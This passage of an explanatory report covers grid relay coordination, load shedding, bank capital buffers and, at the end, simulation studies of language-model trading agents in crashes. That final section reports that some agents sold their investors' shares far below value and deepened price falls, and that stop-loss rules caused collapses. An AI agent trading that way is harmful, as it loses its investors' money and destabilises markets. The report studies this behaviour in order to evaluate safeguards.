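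The claim about Virginia looks weaker now, because the largest event on record came 11 weeks later. The concern about equipment is stronger. Voltage disturbances can affect cooling systems as well as computers, and a rule that demanded more than the equipment could tolerate would cause the outages that backup power is meant to prevent. NERC recognises this in its alert by asking grid companies to work with data centres on ride-through only "up to equipment capability limitations".

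The complaint about unequal treatment also has some merit. NERC's review of the 2024 event mentions similar incidents at oil and gas sites, which the new standards for computing sites do not cover. But wind and solar plants faced this kind of rule before data centres did. Some had electronics that also disconnected during minor disturbances, and PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019.

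In reply to the data centres, PJM says the July fault was routine and the grid's protection cleared it correctly. "They should not disconnect from the grid," said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee. David Souder, who runs system operations at PJM, wants the requirements in place before new sites connect. That is probably easier for the data centres too, because a developer can choose suitable backup equipment before construction, while an existing site may have to change or replace its equipment.

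## How are layered safeguards set so that the nearest acts first?

Ride-through rules keep power plants and data centres connected during disturbances that don't endanger them. But when a line has a fault, something has to disconnect, and engineers try to have only the safeguard nearest the fault trip. They call this selectivity. For example, a short circuit in a lamp should trip the breaker for that room, not the main switch for the building. A selective trip cuts off the fewest customers and usually shifts the least load onto the rest of the grid.

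Any safeguard can fail, so each one needs a backup that trips if, and only if, the nearest safeguard doesn't.

### Missed faults and false trips

A relay is dependable if it trips for every fault in the area it protects, and secure if it doesn't trip for faults elsewhere or when there is no fault. Adding relays can improve either quality while making the other worse.

Suppose a relay misses 1% of the faults it should clear and trips wrongly in 1% of the disturbances that it should leave to others. If different relays make their mistakes independently, combining them gives these results:

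| Arrangement | Faults missed | Wrong trips |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Most backups work like the second row, since each device can trip alone. GE Vernova's *Protection and Control Redundancy Considerations in Medium Voltage Distribution Systems* (2025) describes backup as maintaining dependability "at the expense of security". Two-out-of-three voting, in the last row, improves both dependability and security.

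Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues (2010), in *Line Protection*, made the same comparison for a transmission line. They combined failure rates for relays, breakers, batteries, wiring and human mistakes, and counted a fault as missed if the equipment took more than a tenth of a second to clear it.

| Protection on each line | Faults missed, per million | Unwanted trips a year on 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
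| Basic scheme | 2,562 | 23 |
| Two full systems, either can trip | 168 | 27 |
| Three full systems, two must agree | 160 | 0.9 |
| The same three, allowing for shared errors | 1,170 | 2.0 |
| Three relays, two of them sharing a power supply, a communication channel and measuring equipment | 1,464 | 10 |

The second full system adds few unwanted trips because the basic scheme already has a backup relay at each end that can trip alone. Either full system by itself would cause about 13 unwanted trips a year. Almost all of the 160 missed faults in the third row occur because circuit breakers receive the signal to open but fail to interrupt the current, so adding relays would not prevent them.

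Shared errors weaken the case for voting most. If an engineer miscalculates a setting and enters it in all three relays, all three will be wrong. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that such errors occur at about half the rate of ordinary setting errors. Records from one utility support the concern, since human errors, including wrong settings, caused 45% of its incorrect operations, while relay failures caused only 4.5%. The researchers calculate that careful testing and review would cut the 1,170 missed faults to 266.

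They are less confident in buying relays from different manufacturers, because engineers may make more mistakes with two sets of rules, and different makes can contain the same components. This result depends heavily on the error rates they assumed, and they work for a relay manufacturer. Texas's grid guidelines at the time advised against using two identical systems, because one design flaw could disable both.

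Voting would not have prevented the Sammis–Star line from tripping in 2003, because three working relays with the same zone 3 setting would all have responded to the overload as if it were a fault and signaled a trip.

### Grading by current and by time

Grading means giving relays different settings so that the one nearest a fault trips first. The simplest case is a chain of lines that carries power from one source to customers, with a relay at the start of each line. The fault current passes every relay between the source and the fault, so several could trip.

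A fault further from the source draws less current, because more of the network's impedance lies in its path. Engineers can therefore set a relay to trip only on currents large enough to come from a fault on its own line. Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults*, a chapter in an engineering guide, gives an example where this does not work. On an 11-kilovolt network, a fault at the end of a 200-metre cable draws 8,800 amps. A fault a few metres further on, past the next breaker, draws only about 0.1% less, so a relay cannot distinguish the two. When the supply is weaker, even a fault at the near end of the cable draws at most 6,800 amps, so a relay set to trip at 8,800 amps would not trip for a fault anywhere on the cable.

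The method works much better across a transformer because a transformer has a high impedance. In the same example, a fault beyond a transformer draws 2,200 amps, while a fault on the cable feeding it draws at least 5,250. A relay set at 2,860 amps trips only for the cable fault, with room for error.

Grading by time works even when the fault current is the same at every relay. Four relays in a row, set 0.4 seconds apart, might have delays of 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 seconds, with the shortest furthest from the source. A fault beside the source then lasts three times as long as one at the far end, although it draws the most current and does the most damage.

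Many relays therefore use an inverse-time curve, on which a larger current gives a shorter delay. The standard version is:

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here *t* is the delay in seconds, *I* is the measured current and *Is* is the set current above which the relay starts timing. TMS, the time multiplier setting, scales the delay at every current.

Suppose the downstream relay, further from the source, is set to 100 amps and the upstream relay to 200. A fault beyond both draws 1,000 amps.

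1. The downstream relay measures 10 times its setting. With a TMS of 0.1, it trips after 0.1 × 2.97, or about 0.30 seconds.
2. The upstream relay should wait 0.35 seconds longer, so it should trip after about 0.65 seconds.
3. The upstream relay measures 5 times its setting. With a TMS of 1, it would take 4.28 seconds. Dividing 0.65 by 4.28 gives a TMS of about 0.15.

The extra 0.35 seconds is the grading margin. With old electromechanical relays, Schneider Electric's method allows about 0.1 seconds for the breaker to stop the current, 0.075 for errors in timing and measurement, 0.05 for the upstream relay's disc to stop turning, and 0.1 for safety, for a total of 0.325 seconds. A typical margin for modern digital relays is 0.3 seconds.

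### If the downstream breaker fails

Normally the downstream breaker stops the current about 0.4 seconds after the fault begins, and the upstream relay resets. If that breaker sticks, the current keeps flowing, the upstream relay trips at about 0.65 seconds, and its breaker clears the fault at about 0.75 seconds.

The backup has worked, but everyone supplied through the upstream breaker loses power, including customers on healthy branches. The fault current and the voltage dip also last almost twice as long, and the longer dip could disconnect a data centre that would have tolerated a shorter one.

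On a transmission line, such a long fault could make generators fall out of step. Engineers therefore often add breaker-failure protection, which checks whether current is still flowing shortly after a relay has signalled a breaker to trip. If it is, the protection opens the neighbouring breakers without waiting for distant backup relays.

### Signals between the ends of a line

Power can reach a fault on a transmission line from both ends, so each end has a relay. The fastest zone of a distance relay stops short of the far end, because the relay cannot reliably tell a fault just inside the line from one just beyond it. Schweitzer and colleagues assume that the fast zones at both ends cover only about 45% of a line's faults. For the rest, the two relays must communicate to trip quickly without disconnecting healthy lines.

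In a permissive scheme, the relay at each end of a line signals the other when it detects a fault in the direction of the line. A relay trips at once only if it detects such a fault and receives this signal. In a blocking scheme, a relay that detects a fault behind it, outside the line, sends a signal that stops the relay at the far end from tripping. If the far relay detects a fault and receives no such signal, it trips.

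Permissive and blocking schemes differ most when the communication channel fails. A permissive scheme can no longer trip quickly for faults that require a signal, while a blocking scheme still clears them but may also trip for a fault on another line. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that a blocking scheme would miss 2,122 faults per million, compared with 2,562 for a permissive scheme, but would cause 49 unwanted trips a year across 1,000 lines instead of 23. They assume that communication equipment fails to deliver a real signal about ten times as often as it produces a false one, so a scheme that trips when no signal arrives has more unwanted trips.

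ABB's *Relay Coordination* lists interlocking and differential protection among the other ways to achieve selectivity. With interlocking, a downstream relay that detects a fault sends a signal that delays the upstream relay. Faults on the upstream relay's own line produce no such signal, so it can trip after a short delay. Differential protection compares the current entering a line with the current leaving it, and trips if they don't match.

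### When the settings go out of date

Engineers calculate settings from a study of the grid as it is, or as they expect it to be. In the example with two relays, suppose a new power station later doubles the fault current to 2,000 amps. The downstream relay then trips after 0.23 seconds and the upstream one after 0.45, which shrinks the margin from about 0.35 seconds to 0.22. With slow equipment, both could trip.

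If power stations close and the fault current drops to 400 amps, the nearest relay still acts first, but the upstream backup relay takes 1.5 seconds. Below 200 amps, it doesn't act at all. Small fault currents can also make relays act in the wrong order when engineers use a fixed margin. A relay that should take 5 seconds may be 7.5% late and still meet its specification. That is 0.375 seconds, more than the margin in the example.

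FERC's *Order No. 847* (2018) approved PRC-027-1, a North American standard for keeping relays coordinated. According to ReliabilityFirst (2021), one of the regional bodies that oversee the grid, the standard addresses the risks that new settings will not fit with existing ones and that fault current will change over time. Owners can repeat the coordination study within six calendar years. Alternatively, they can compare the fault current with a baseline within the same period and repeat the study if the current has changed by at least 15%, according to Texas RE's *Protection System Standards* (2024).

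The 15% limit looks reasonable for the two relays in the example, since a rise of that size would still leave a margin of 0.31 seconds. Six years is harder to defend where the grid is changing quickly. The Ontario relay that started the 1965 blackout lost nearly all of its margin in about two years.

Neighbouring relays may also belong to different companies. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, requires local network companies to grade their relays with the national grid's backup relays in both current and time. Grading works only if each company knows the other's settings.

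### Cutting off customers before generators disconnect

Making relays wait longer the farther they are from a fault works because a fault is in a particular place, where the nearest relay can clear it. In 2003, the delay on zone 3 relays did not help, because the overload stretched across northern Ohio and no relay could clear it.

A shortage of generation lowers the frequency across the whole grid, so no safeguard is nearest to it, and engineers have to decide which kind acts first. Generators disconnect at low frequency to protect their turbines, but each disconnection worsens the shortage and can bring other generators to their thresholds. Load shedding reduces the shortage, so it has to start first, at a higher frequency than the generators' trips.

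The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) set these levels for grids that normally run at 50 hertz:

| Area | First cut | Load cut by then | Last required cut | Load cut by then | Minimum steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 49.0 Hz | 5% | 48.0 Hz | 45% | 6 |
| Nordic countries | 48.7–48.8 Hz | 5% | 48.0 Hz | 30% | 2 |
| Great Britain | 48.8 Hz | 5% | 48.0 Hz | 50% | 4 |
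| Ireland | 48.85 Hz | 6% | 48.5 Hz | 60% | 6 |

ENTSO-E's *Technical background for the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection requirements* (2014) explains why the continental range runs from 49 to 48 hertz. Starting the cuts at 49 gives power stations' reserves a chance to restore the balance first. Generators must be able to keep running down to 47.5 hertz, so ending the cuts at 48 leaves half a hertz in which the frequency can recover before they disconnect.

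A deliberate delay helps keep relays on a chain of lines in order, but it would be dangerous in a scheme that cuts off customers as the grid's frequency falls. The European Commission (2017) tells grid companies to avoid adding one. If the frequency is falling by 1 hertz a second and each cut takes 0.3 seconds, the frequency passes three more thresholds, spaced 0.1 hertz apart, before the first cut takes effect. The scheme may then cut off far too many customers. ENTSO-E recommends a total time of at most 0.15 seconds for each cut.

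Cutting too much load pushes the frequency above normal, which can also disconnect generators. In ENTSO-E's simulations, four steps of 12.5% caused this overshoot. Plans that cut only 20% of the load in total could not restore the frequency after large losses. The best results came from eight to ten equal steps that cut 40 to 50% in total.

North America's grids run at 60 hertz. NERC's current standard, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, requires planners to simulate shortages of up to 25% of the load. In the simulations, load shedding must keep the frequency at or above 58.0 hertz for the first two seconds, and above a rising curve after that. A second curve, for generator trips, starts at 57.8 hertz and stays 0.2 hertz below the load-shedding curve for the first minute. If a larger generator would trip above this second curve, planners must include that trip in the simulation.

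NERC's *Consideration of Comments on Underfrequency Load Shedding* (2010) records that the drafters took the generator curve from the standard they were proposing for generators' own settings, so that the two would match. FERC (2025) approved the latest version of that standard, PRC-024-4, and a separate one for solar farms and other plants that connect through power electronics. Both took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Ianni's *Protection System Settings*.

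On 4 November 2006, Europe's grid split into separate areas and its safeguards acted in the wrong order. ENTSO-E reports that the western area, with a load of 190 gigawatts, was short of 8.9 gigawatts. The low frequency then caused another 10.9 gigawatts of generation to disconnect, which more than doubled the shortage. Some wind plants were set to disconnect at about 49.5 hertz, well above the frequency at which load shedding began. Load shedding helped to stop the fall in frequency, but it had to make up for the disconnected generation as well as the original shortage.

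Correct frequency settings cannot prevent trips caused by something else, such as the high voltage in Spain in 2025. NERC's standard partly addresses the high voltage that load shedding can cause by requiring transmission owners to switch lines, capacitors and reactors automatically where a load-shedding plan calls for it. But planners have to reassess their plans only once every five years, and the required simulations cover only shortages of up to 25%.

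## Should a safeguard be judged by its owner's safety or the system's?

Grid planners can make load shedding start before generators disconnect, because common standards cover both. Banks and funds set most of their limits separately, each to protect itself. Microprudential regulation aims to protect individual institutions, and macroprudential regulation the financial system as a whole. In a falling market, the two can call for opposite actions from the same bank.

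### The case for judging each firm alone

Crockett (2000), in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, summarised the microprudential view as "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". Crockett, who then ran the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, thought this view was inadequate, but it has a good deal in its favour.

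A bank's managers know what it owns and owes much better than outsiders do. A supervisor can check a limit against the bank's accounts, but there is no similar way to check how the bank would affect other banks in a future crisis. Firm-level limits also address the most common source of trouble, a firm that has taken too much risk, as AIG had.

The limits also matter for incentives, because a bank with a lot of debt may be tempted to gamble with its lenders' money. *Modelling Financial Turmoil through Endogenous Risk and Risk Appetite* (Zigrand, 2010) criticises the effects of VaR limits but accepts that limits on risk-taking can restrain such gambling.

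### The case for judging the system

Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, disputes both parts of the microprudential view that sound institutions are necessary and sufficient for a sound system. An economy can survive the failure of some banks, and a supervisor who tries to prevent every failure encourages carelessness, so incentives are an argument against strict microprudential regulation as well as for it. Nor are sound institutions sufficient, since the steps each firm takes to stay sound may harm the others.

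A banking system can also be fragile even when every bank in it looks safe. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crocket and colleagues, 2009), usually called the Geneva report, illustrates this with an example from the economist Martin Hellwig. A saver deposits money that she can withdraw at any time. Her bank lends it to a second bank for one week, the second lends it to a third for two weeks, and so on. With 50 banks in the chain, the last one lends to a customer for 50 weeks. Each bank lends for only a week longer than it borrows, but the system as a whole funds a 50-week loan with a deposit that the saver can withdraw at any time.

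Diversification can mislead supervisors in a similar way. If every bank holds the same broad mix of loans, each looks safer than a bank that lends in only one region, but a shock large enough to bankrupt one will probably bankrupt them all.

In his 2000 essay *Sending the herd off the cliff edge*, the economist Avinash Persaud applied the argument to daily loss limits like those based on VaR. He wrote that such a limit works well if only one or two banks follow it, but adds to the danger if every bank does. Crockett and Persaud both helped write the Geneva report, so these writers are not fully independent of one another.

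### Two banks that own the same bond

Suppose two banks each own $100 million of the same bond and owe $92 million, leaving each with $8 million of capital. Each measures its safety by the ratio of its capital to its assets. After some worrying news, each considers selling half its bonds to repay debt. Every $50 million of sales lowers the price by 2.5% of its original level, and sellers receive the lower price.

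| | Bond price | Bank A's capital ratio | Bank B's capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sells | 100 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Only A sells | 97.5 | 11.3% | 5.6% |
| Both sell | 95 | 6.3% | 6.3% |

If only A sells, it loses $2.5 million, but its ratio rises because its remaining $5.5 million of capital supports less than half as many assets. B also loses $2.5 million and still has all its bonds, so its ratio falls to 5.6%. If B expects A to sell, it does better to sell too, which would leave it at 6.3%. Each bank is therefore safer selling whatever the other does, but if both sell, they both end up below the 8% they would have had if neither had sold.

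When A decides to sell, it considers its own loss but ignores the $2.5 million that its sale costs B. Economists call such a cost to others an externality. Brunnermeier and colleagues argue that the externality forced sales impose on other firms is probably the main reason to regulate banks.

The result depends on how far sales move the price. If each $50 million sold lowered the price by only 1%, both banks could sell and reach 12.2% without any conflict between their interests and the system's. Conflict begins when each $50 million lowers the price by about 2.1%. Above about 2.7%, a bank does better to hold if it expects the other to sell, but each would still prefer to be the only seller until the drop reaches about 4.2%.

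Daily turnover is a poor guide to this number. *Liquidity Black Holes* (2024) describes a hypothetical market with just two traders, one of whom wants to buy whenever the other wants to sell. The market is tiny, but trades hardly move the price. A much larger market can be harder to sell in if everyone wants to sell at the same time.

How long the price stays low also matters. If the price returned to 100 after both banks had sold, each bank would have a ratio of 11% but would be $2.5 million poorer than if it had not sold, and the buyers would have made that money.

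### Do firms react in the same way?

The American investment banks that Adrian and Shin studied followed the VaR rule closely in the 2008 crisis, when similar reactions do the most harm. They usually followed it only loosely, which gives some support to those who favour firm-level rules and accept this arithmetic but doubt that real firms all sell together.

Other evidence points to similar reactions but doesn't settle how much they matter. CFA Institute (2013) summarises a study of the German stock market in which much of the herding by large investors appeared unintentional and could have come from common risk practices, especially VaR. Persaud counted 78 currency crashes in 72 countries between September 1992 and 2000, with 70% of them in three years. The crises of the late 1990s spread from Thailand and Indonesia to Korea, Russia and Brazil, which traded little with one another but shared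 investors. This is consistent with investors selling one country's assets after losing money in another, although common bad news could also make crashes cluster.

Persaud hoped that lightly regulated investors, such as hedge funds, would buy when banks had to sell. Kellard (2020) finds that hedge funds herd too, with some evidence that they do so less than other large investors. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), a small number of hedge funds use a lot of borrowed money to make similar trades in several countries' government bonds. After war broke out in the Middle East in late February 2026, hedge funds reduced their positions and amplified the moves in gilt yields. A fund with no regulatory limit still has to sell if its lenders demand it, so investors who have not borrowed are more dependable buyers.

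### Can supervisors recognise bad times?

Measured risk is usually lowest near the peak of a boom, and supervisors' standard indicators don't correct this. BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) describes them as figures for individual firms added up to a national total, which show little about how one firm's weakness might affect another.

Supervisors who see a danger may still find it hard to act. Brunnermeier and colleagues think political pressure stops them from restraining a boom while lenders, borrowers and politicians are enjoying it. They therefore want rules that automatically raise capital requirements when credit grows too fast. *Financial policy, monetary policy and macroprudential regulation* (2011), from the British think tank Policy Exchange, argues that supervisors' discretion works better than hard rules.

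Authorities can also disagree in a downturn. Borio recalls that in the early 1990s the Federal Reserve worried that another American regulator was increasing overall risk by getting tougher on property loans.

Crockett's solution was to build up defences in good times without trying to predict when those times would end. The Bank of England now does something similar with its countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks must have in normal times and that the Bank can stop requiring in a crisis. The Bank's normal setting is 2% of risk-weighted assets, and it kept the buffer there in June 2026. Because the buffer is already in place in normal times, the Bank has to recognise a crisis that has already started, which is much easier than spotting a dangerous boom.

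### Who pays if a bank is told to hold?

In the example with two banks, the supervisor could keep both ratios at 8% by telling the banks not to sell. But suppose the bond turns out to be worth only 90, because its issuer really is likely to default. If the banks had kept all their bonds, each would have $90 million of assets and $92 million of debt, and would be insolvent. If both had sold half at 95, each would have $45 million of bonds and $44.5 million of debt, and would be barely solvent.

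The strongest objection to overriding a bank's own limits is that, in the middle of a crisis, supervisors often can't tell whether forced sales are pushing a bond's price below what it is worth or bad news justifies the price. An order to hold the bond protects the system in the first case, but in the second it shifts losses from potential buyers to the bank's shareholders, and then to its lenders, the deposit insurer or taxpayers.

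Ride-through rules raise the same question, because a data centre that stays connected during a disturbance accepts some risk for the benefit of the grid. The tolerance of its equipment limits how much risk it can accept, as capital does for a bank.

It therefore makes sense to use both standards for different decisions. A firm's own safety should determine how much risk it may take in normal times. The effect on the system should determine how much spare capital the firm needs and what it must do when it reaches a limit, assuming that similar firms reach theirs at the same time. Brunnermeier and colleagues take a similar position, calling microprudential regulation "valid and necessary" but insufficient on its own.

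### Buffers that supervisors can release

Suppose the two banks must have capital of at least 8%, of which two percentage points are a releasable buffer. Bad news lowers the bond's price by 1.5%, and each bank's ratio falls to 6.6%. Each would have to sell about $17 million of bonds to get back to 8%, even if the sales didn't move the price. If the supervisor releases the buffer, the requirement drops to 6% and neither bank has to sell.

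The Bank of England cut its countercyclical capital buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Mathur and colleagues that compared banks by how much the cut lowered their capital requirements. Banks with the largest reductions tightened lending conditions less and were less likely to take defensive steps such as shrinking their balance sheets. This is encouraging, but these banks were generally those that lent most in Britain, so government support for British borrowers may explain some of the difference.

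Banks made much less use of the buffers that stayed in place. Few let their capital fall into them in 2020, partly because government support kept loan losses low. Their behavior that year therefore doesn't show what they would do in a crisis that caused large losses.

The Bank's 2026 review gives several reasons why banks avoid using these buffers. A bank that uses its buffer faces automatic restrictions on payments such as dividends. It may not know how quickly supervisors will want it to rebuild the buffer, and it may worry about looking weak to investors and rating agencies. If a bank is afraid to use its buffer, the top of the buffer becomes its real threshold, and it may start cutting back earlier than it would have without a buffer.

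The Bank wants to move towards a single buffer that it can release in a crisis and that banks can use without automatic restrictions on payments. In the meantime, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Statement on enhancing the usability and releasability of capital buffers* (2026) makes clear that the authority, which supervises British banks, could also release the extra buffers of large domestic banks. It would then have to give banks time to rebuild them, because a bank that expected to have to rebuild its buffer quickly would have little reason to use it.

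It is still uncertain how much capital banks need. Zigrand says regulators would have to use trial and error to find the level below which banks amplify shocks instead of absorbing them. In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its capital benchmark for the whole banking system from about 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets, which is towards the lower end of academic estimates of the best level.

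Buffers outside the banks were tested in 2026, when the gilt market coped with heavy trading after the war began. The Bank of England partly credits the greater strength of LDI funds, which caused so much trouble in 2022. The Bank is judging its own policy, but one would expect the funds' larger buffers to help.

### Risk measures and margins that change less

After the 2008 crisis, international rules made banks calculate a second VaR from a year of severe market stress and add it to the ordinary one when working out their required capital. If volatility is 1% in ordinary times and 2% in the stressed year, a rise in current volatility to 1.5% increases the ordinary VaR by half but the total by only a sixth. However, the bank needs three times as much capital in calm periods as it would with the ordinary VaR alone. The change also doesn't affect a trading desk's internal limit if that limit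 still follows recent volatility.

Steadier margins work in much the same way. When an investor borrows against a bond, the haircut is the share of the price the investor must pay with its own money. Brunnermeier and colleagues reprint International Monetary Fund figures in which the haircut on US Treasury bonds rose from 0.25% in April 2007 to 3% in August 2008. A fund with $3 million of its own could hold up to $1.2 billion of Treasuries at the first haircut but only $100 million at the second, so a fund holding the maximum would have had to sell more than nine-tenths of its Treasuries. If the haircut had started at 2%, the fund could have held only $150 million at first and would have had to sell a third.

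This example shows why a small increase from a very low haircut can force very large sales. The European rule that lets clearing houses collect extra collateral in calm periods relies on the same principle. But according to Zigrand, clearing houses can also strengthen the feedback because they settle gains and losses every day. If clearing houses specialise in different assets, a firm also can't use a gain at one to cover a loss at another.

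### Testing everyone at once

In 2009 Brunnermeier and colleagues reported that attempts to include firms' reactions in stress tests had achieved little. The Bank of England has since tried a system-wide exploratory scenario, in which it gives banks, funds and other investors the same hypothetical shock, asks how each would respond, and examines the combined effect.

The first exercise led the Bank to explore changes to the gilt repo market, where investors borrow against gilts. In July 2026 a second exercise was examining private markets, including loans to companies by investment funds. These tests can show that several firms plan to sell to the same buyer, which none of them could find out alone.

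It is less obvious how supervisors should respond to such a discovery. Persaud warned that stricter requirements for a crowded market could worsen the rush to leave it. He suggested that supervisors require extra capital from the banks involved without naming the market.

The tests' accuracy also depends on how well firms predict their own behaviour. A fund can say it would buy during a crash, but then sell in a real one when its lenders ask for more collateral. The Bank could check how reliable these predictions are by comparing firms' answers in the first exercise with what the same firms did in the gilt market in 2026.

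## What do AI trading agents with risk rules do in a falling market?

Researchers can test how an AI trading agent responds to a crash by showing it a falling price and recording its orders, whereas supervisors who ask a fund how it would behave have to trust its answer. Many of these agents run on a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, and one model can trade for thousands of investors at once. Robinhood, an American broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. So far, the evidence on how such agents behave together in a crash comes from simulations.

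### Three language models in the same crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, measured how three language models trade: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 108 market descriptions, three times each. Each description included a share's recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, either just bought or already down 3%. The model could buy, sell or hold.

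The models reacted very differently to falling prices. Without any news, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases where the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought more if the holding was new, but sold in up to a third of cases if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market for a single stock worth $100 a share and added agents that traded the way each model had. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, which is about how long one published trading system takes. Value traders in the market bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

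In the main test, an outside seller sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, or 733 a second. The value traders buy at that rate only when the price is about $9.20 too low, so without AI agents the price falls by 9.2% and then recovers. If 400 agents all sold their shares within four minutes, they would add another 500 shares a second, and the price would have to fall by about $6 more to attract enough buying.

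The table gives the average deepest fall over 50 runs with 400 agents. The smaller sale is 120,000 shares over ten minutes.

| | Large sale: Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini | Smaller sale: Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Agents that halt at a loss limit | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

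DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the large fall. They sold about two-thirds of their investors' shares at prices at least 5% below the true value, and those investors ended the hour 6.9% worse off than if they had kept their shares. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell further, by 35.9%, because the same shares reached the value traders four times as fast.

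Whether Luna is harmless depends on its instructions. When Wang and Saxena told each agent to act as one of five types of investor, the Luna agents acting as momentum traders sold as the price fell, and the total fall was 12.7% instead of 9.2%.

The size of the effect is also specific to a thinly traded share, since selling $12 million over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. But DeepSeek agents deepened the large fall by at least 3.5 percentage points in all 15 tested versions of the market, including one with twice as many value traders.

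### Halting or selling at the same loss

The loss limit in the table stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full holding. It also caps the agent's holding at 300 shares. The limit removed all of the agents' effect on the large fall and most of their effect on the smaller one.

Wang and Saxena also tested a stop-loss that sells the whole holding at the same 3% threshold. They ran it 450 times, across all three models and three kinds of shock, the third being a false news report. The price fell by more than half in 400 of those runs.

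One agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one. Even at the calm rate, 400 agents selling at once would lower the price of a $100 share by $48 before the value traders could respond. The 50 runs without a collapse were probably the ones with Luna agents and the smaller sale, since a 2.6% fall doesn't reach a 3% threshold.

The stop-loss was therefore worse than having no safeguard, especially for Luna agents. They had no effect on the large fall when they could trade freely, but the price collapsed in every run once they had stop-losses. The collapse is an extreme case, because real investors buy at different prices and choose different thresholds, so their sales would be more spread out. But the test isolates the effect of selling rather than halting better than any of the historical episodes do.

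Another safeguard freezes all the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. It also brought both falls back to their size without AI agents, but it sometimes trips when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, or about 24 minutes in total for Gemini. Gemini agents buy when the price dips, so their own trades move it enough to trip the freeze. A less sensitive threshold reduced the false halts to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour. With the loss limit also in place, it still kept the agents from deepening any fall by more than 1.5 percentage points.

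Stop-losses bypassed the freeze, so it did not help against them. With both in place, the large sale caused a collapse in all 150 runs.

Halting works this well partly because the simulated value traders never withdraw. They follow a fixed rule, buy more as the price falls, and don't run out of money. Many real buyers left during the Flash Crash of 2010. Wang and Saxena allowed for some of this by making each sale move the price up to five times as far when the market was volatile. In one test they also halved the value traders' buying, and the loss limit and the freeze together still kept the agents from adding more than about a percentage point to any fall. But a market with fewer buyers from the start is easier to survive than one whose buyers leave halfway through a fall.

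A halted agent also stops buying. This has little effect in the simulation, where the value traders do most of the buying, but it could matter a great deal in a market that relied on AI agents to buy.

It is also unclear how many real agents have either kind of safeguard. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic trading systems, and none enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. Brokers and commercial developers may add their own safeguards.

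### Why a larger crowd may not average out its mistakes

When many traders' mistakes are unrelated, one trader's unjustified sale tends to offset another's unjustified purchase. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, worked out how much of this offsetting remains when the traders are language models that reason similarly.

They divide each agent's trade into two parts. One part responds to the gap between the price and the share's true value, and pushes the price toward that value. The remainder includes reactions to recent trends, commentary and the agent's own holdings. Suppose there are *N* agents, each agent's remainder has a variance of σ², and the average correlation between two agents' remainders is ρ. A correlation of 0 means the remainders are unrelated, and 1 means they always move together.

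To find the variance of the average remainder, add up the *N* individual variances and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances between different agents, each equal to ρσ², and divide by *N*²:

variance of the average = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

As *N* grows, (1 − ρ)σ² / *N* shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same. If the correlation is 0.5, the average of ten agents has 55% of the variance of a single agent, and the average of 100 has 50.5%. If the 100 agents were independent, the figure would be 1%.

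Ross and colleagues estimated the correlation between agents' mistakes by giving seven language models the same 64 market scenarios and removing the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value. The remaining trades of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging across any number of agents would still leave about half of that, 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48, so even an unlimited number of such agents would average out their mistakes only about as well as two independent traders.

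Models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, traded more alike. Across the 21 possible pairs of models, the pair's average score accounted for 58% of the variation in how closely their trades matched. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference.

The link with capability is suggestive, but the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they provide less independent evidence than 21 unrelated pairs would. Only a few pairs came from the same company, so the test could easily have missed a difference. The result does not mean that all capable models sell together in a crash, since DeepSeek and Luna responded to falling prices in completely different ways.

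### Agreement on sound and misleading information

Agents that behave alike can also make a market work better. Ross and colleagues simulated a share whose true value rises from $100 to $120 and later drops to $90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of one language model. The price followed the true value more closely as the number of copies grew. When the share was worth $120 and traded at $100, all the copies bought, which corrected the price faster.

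The models that responded most strongly to the gap were the most accurate. At full participation, copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite left an average error of about $1.33, compared with $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which traded more cautiously.

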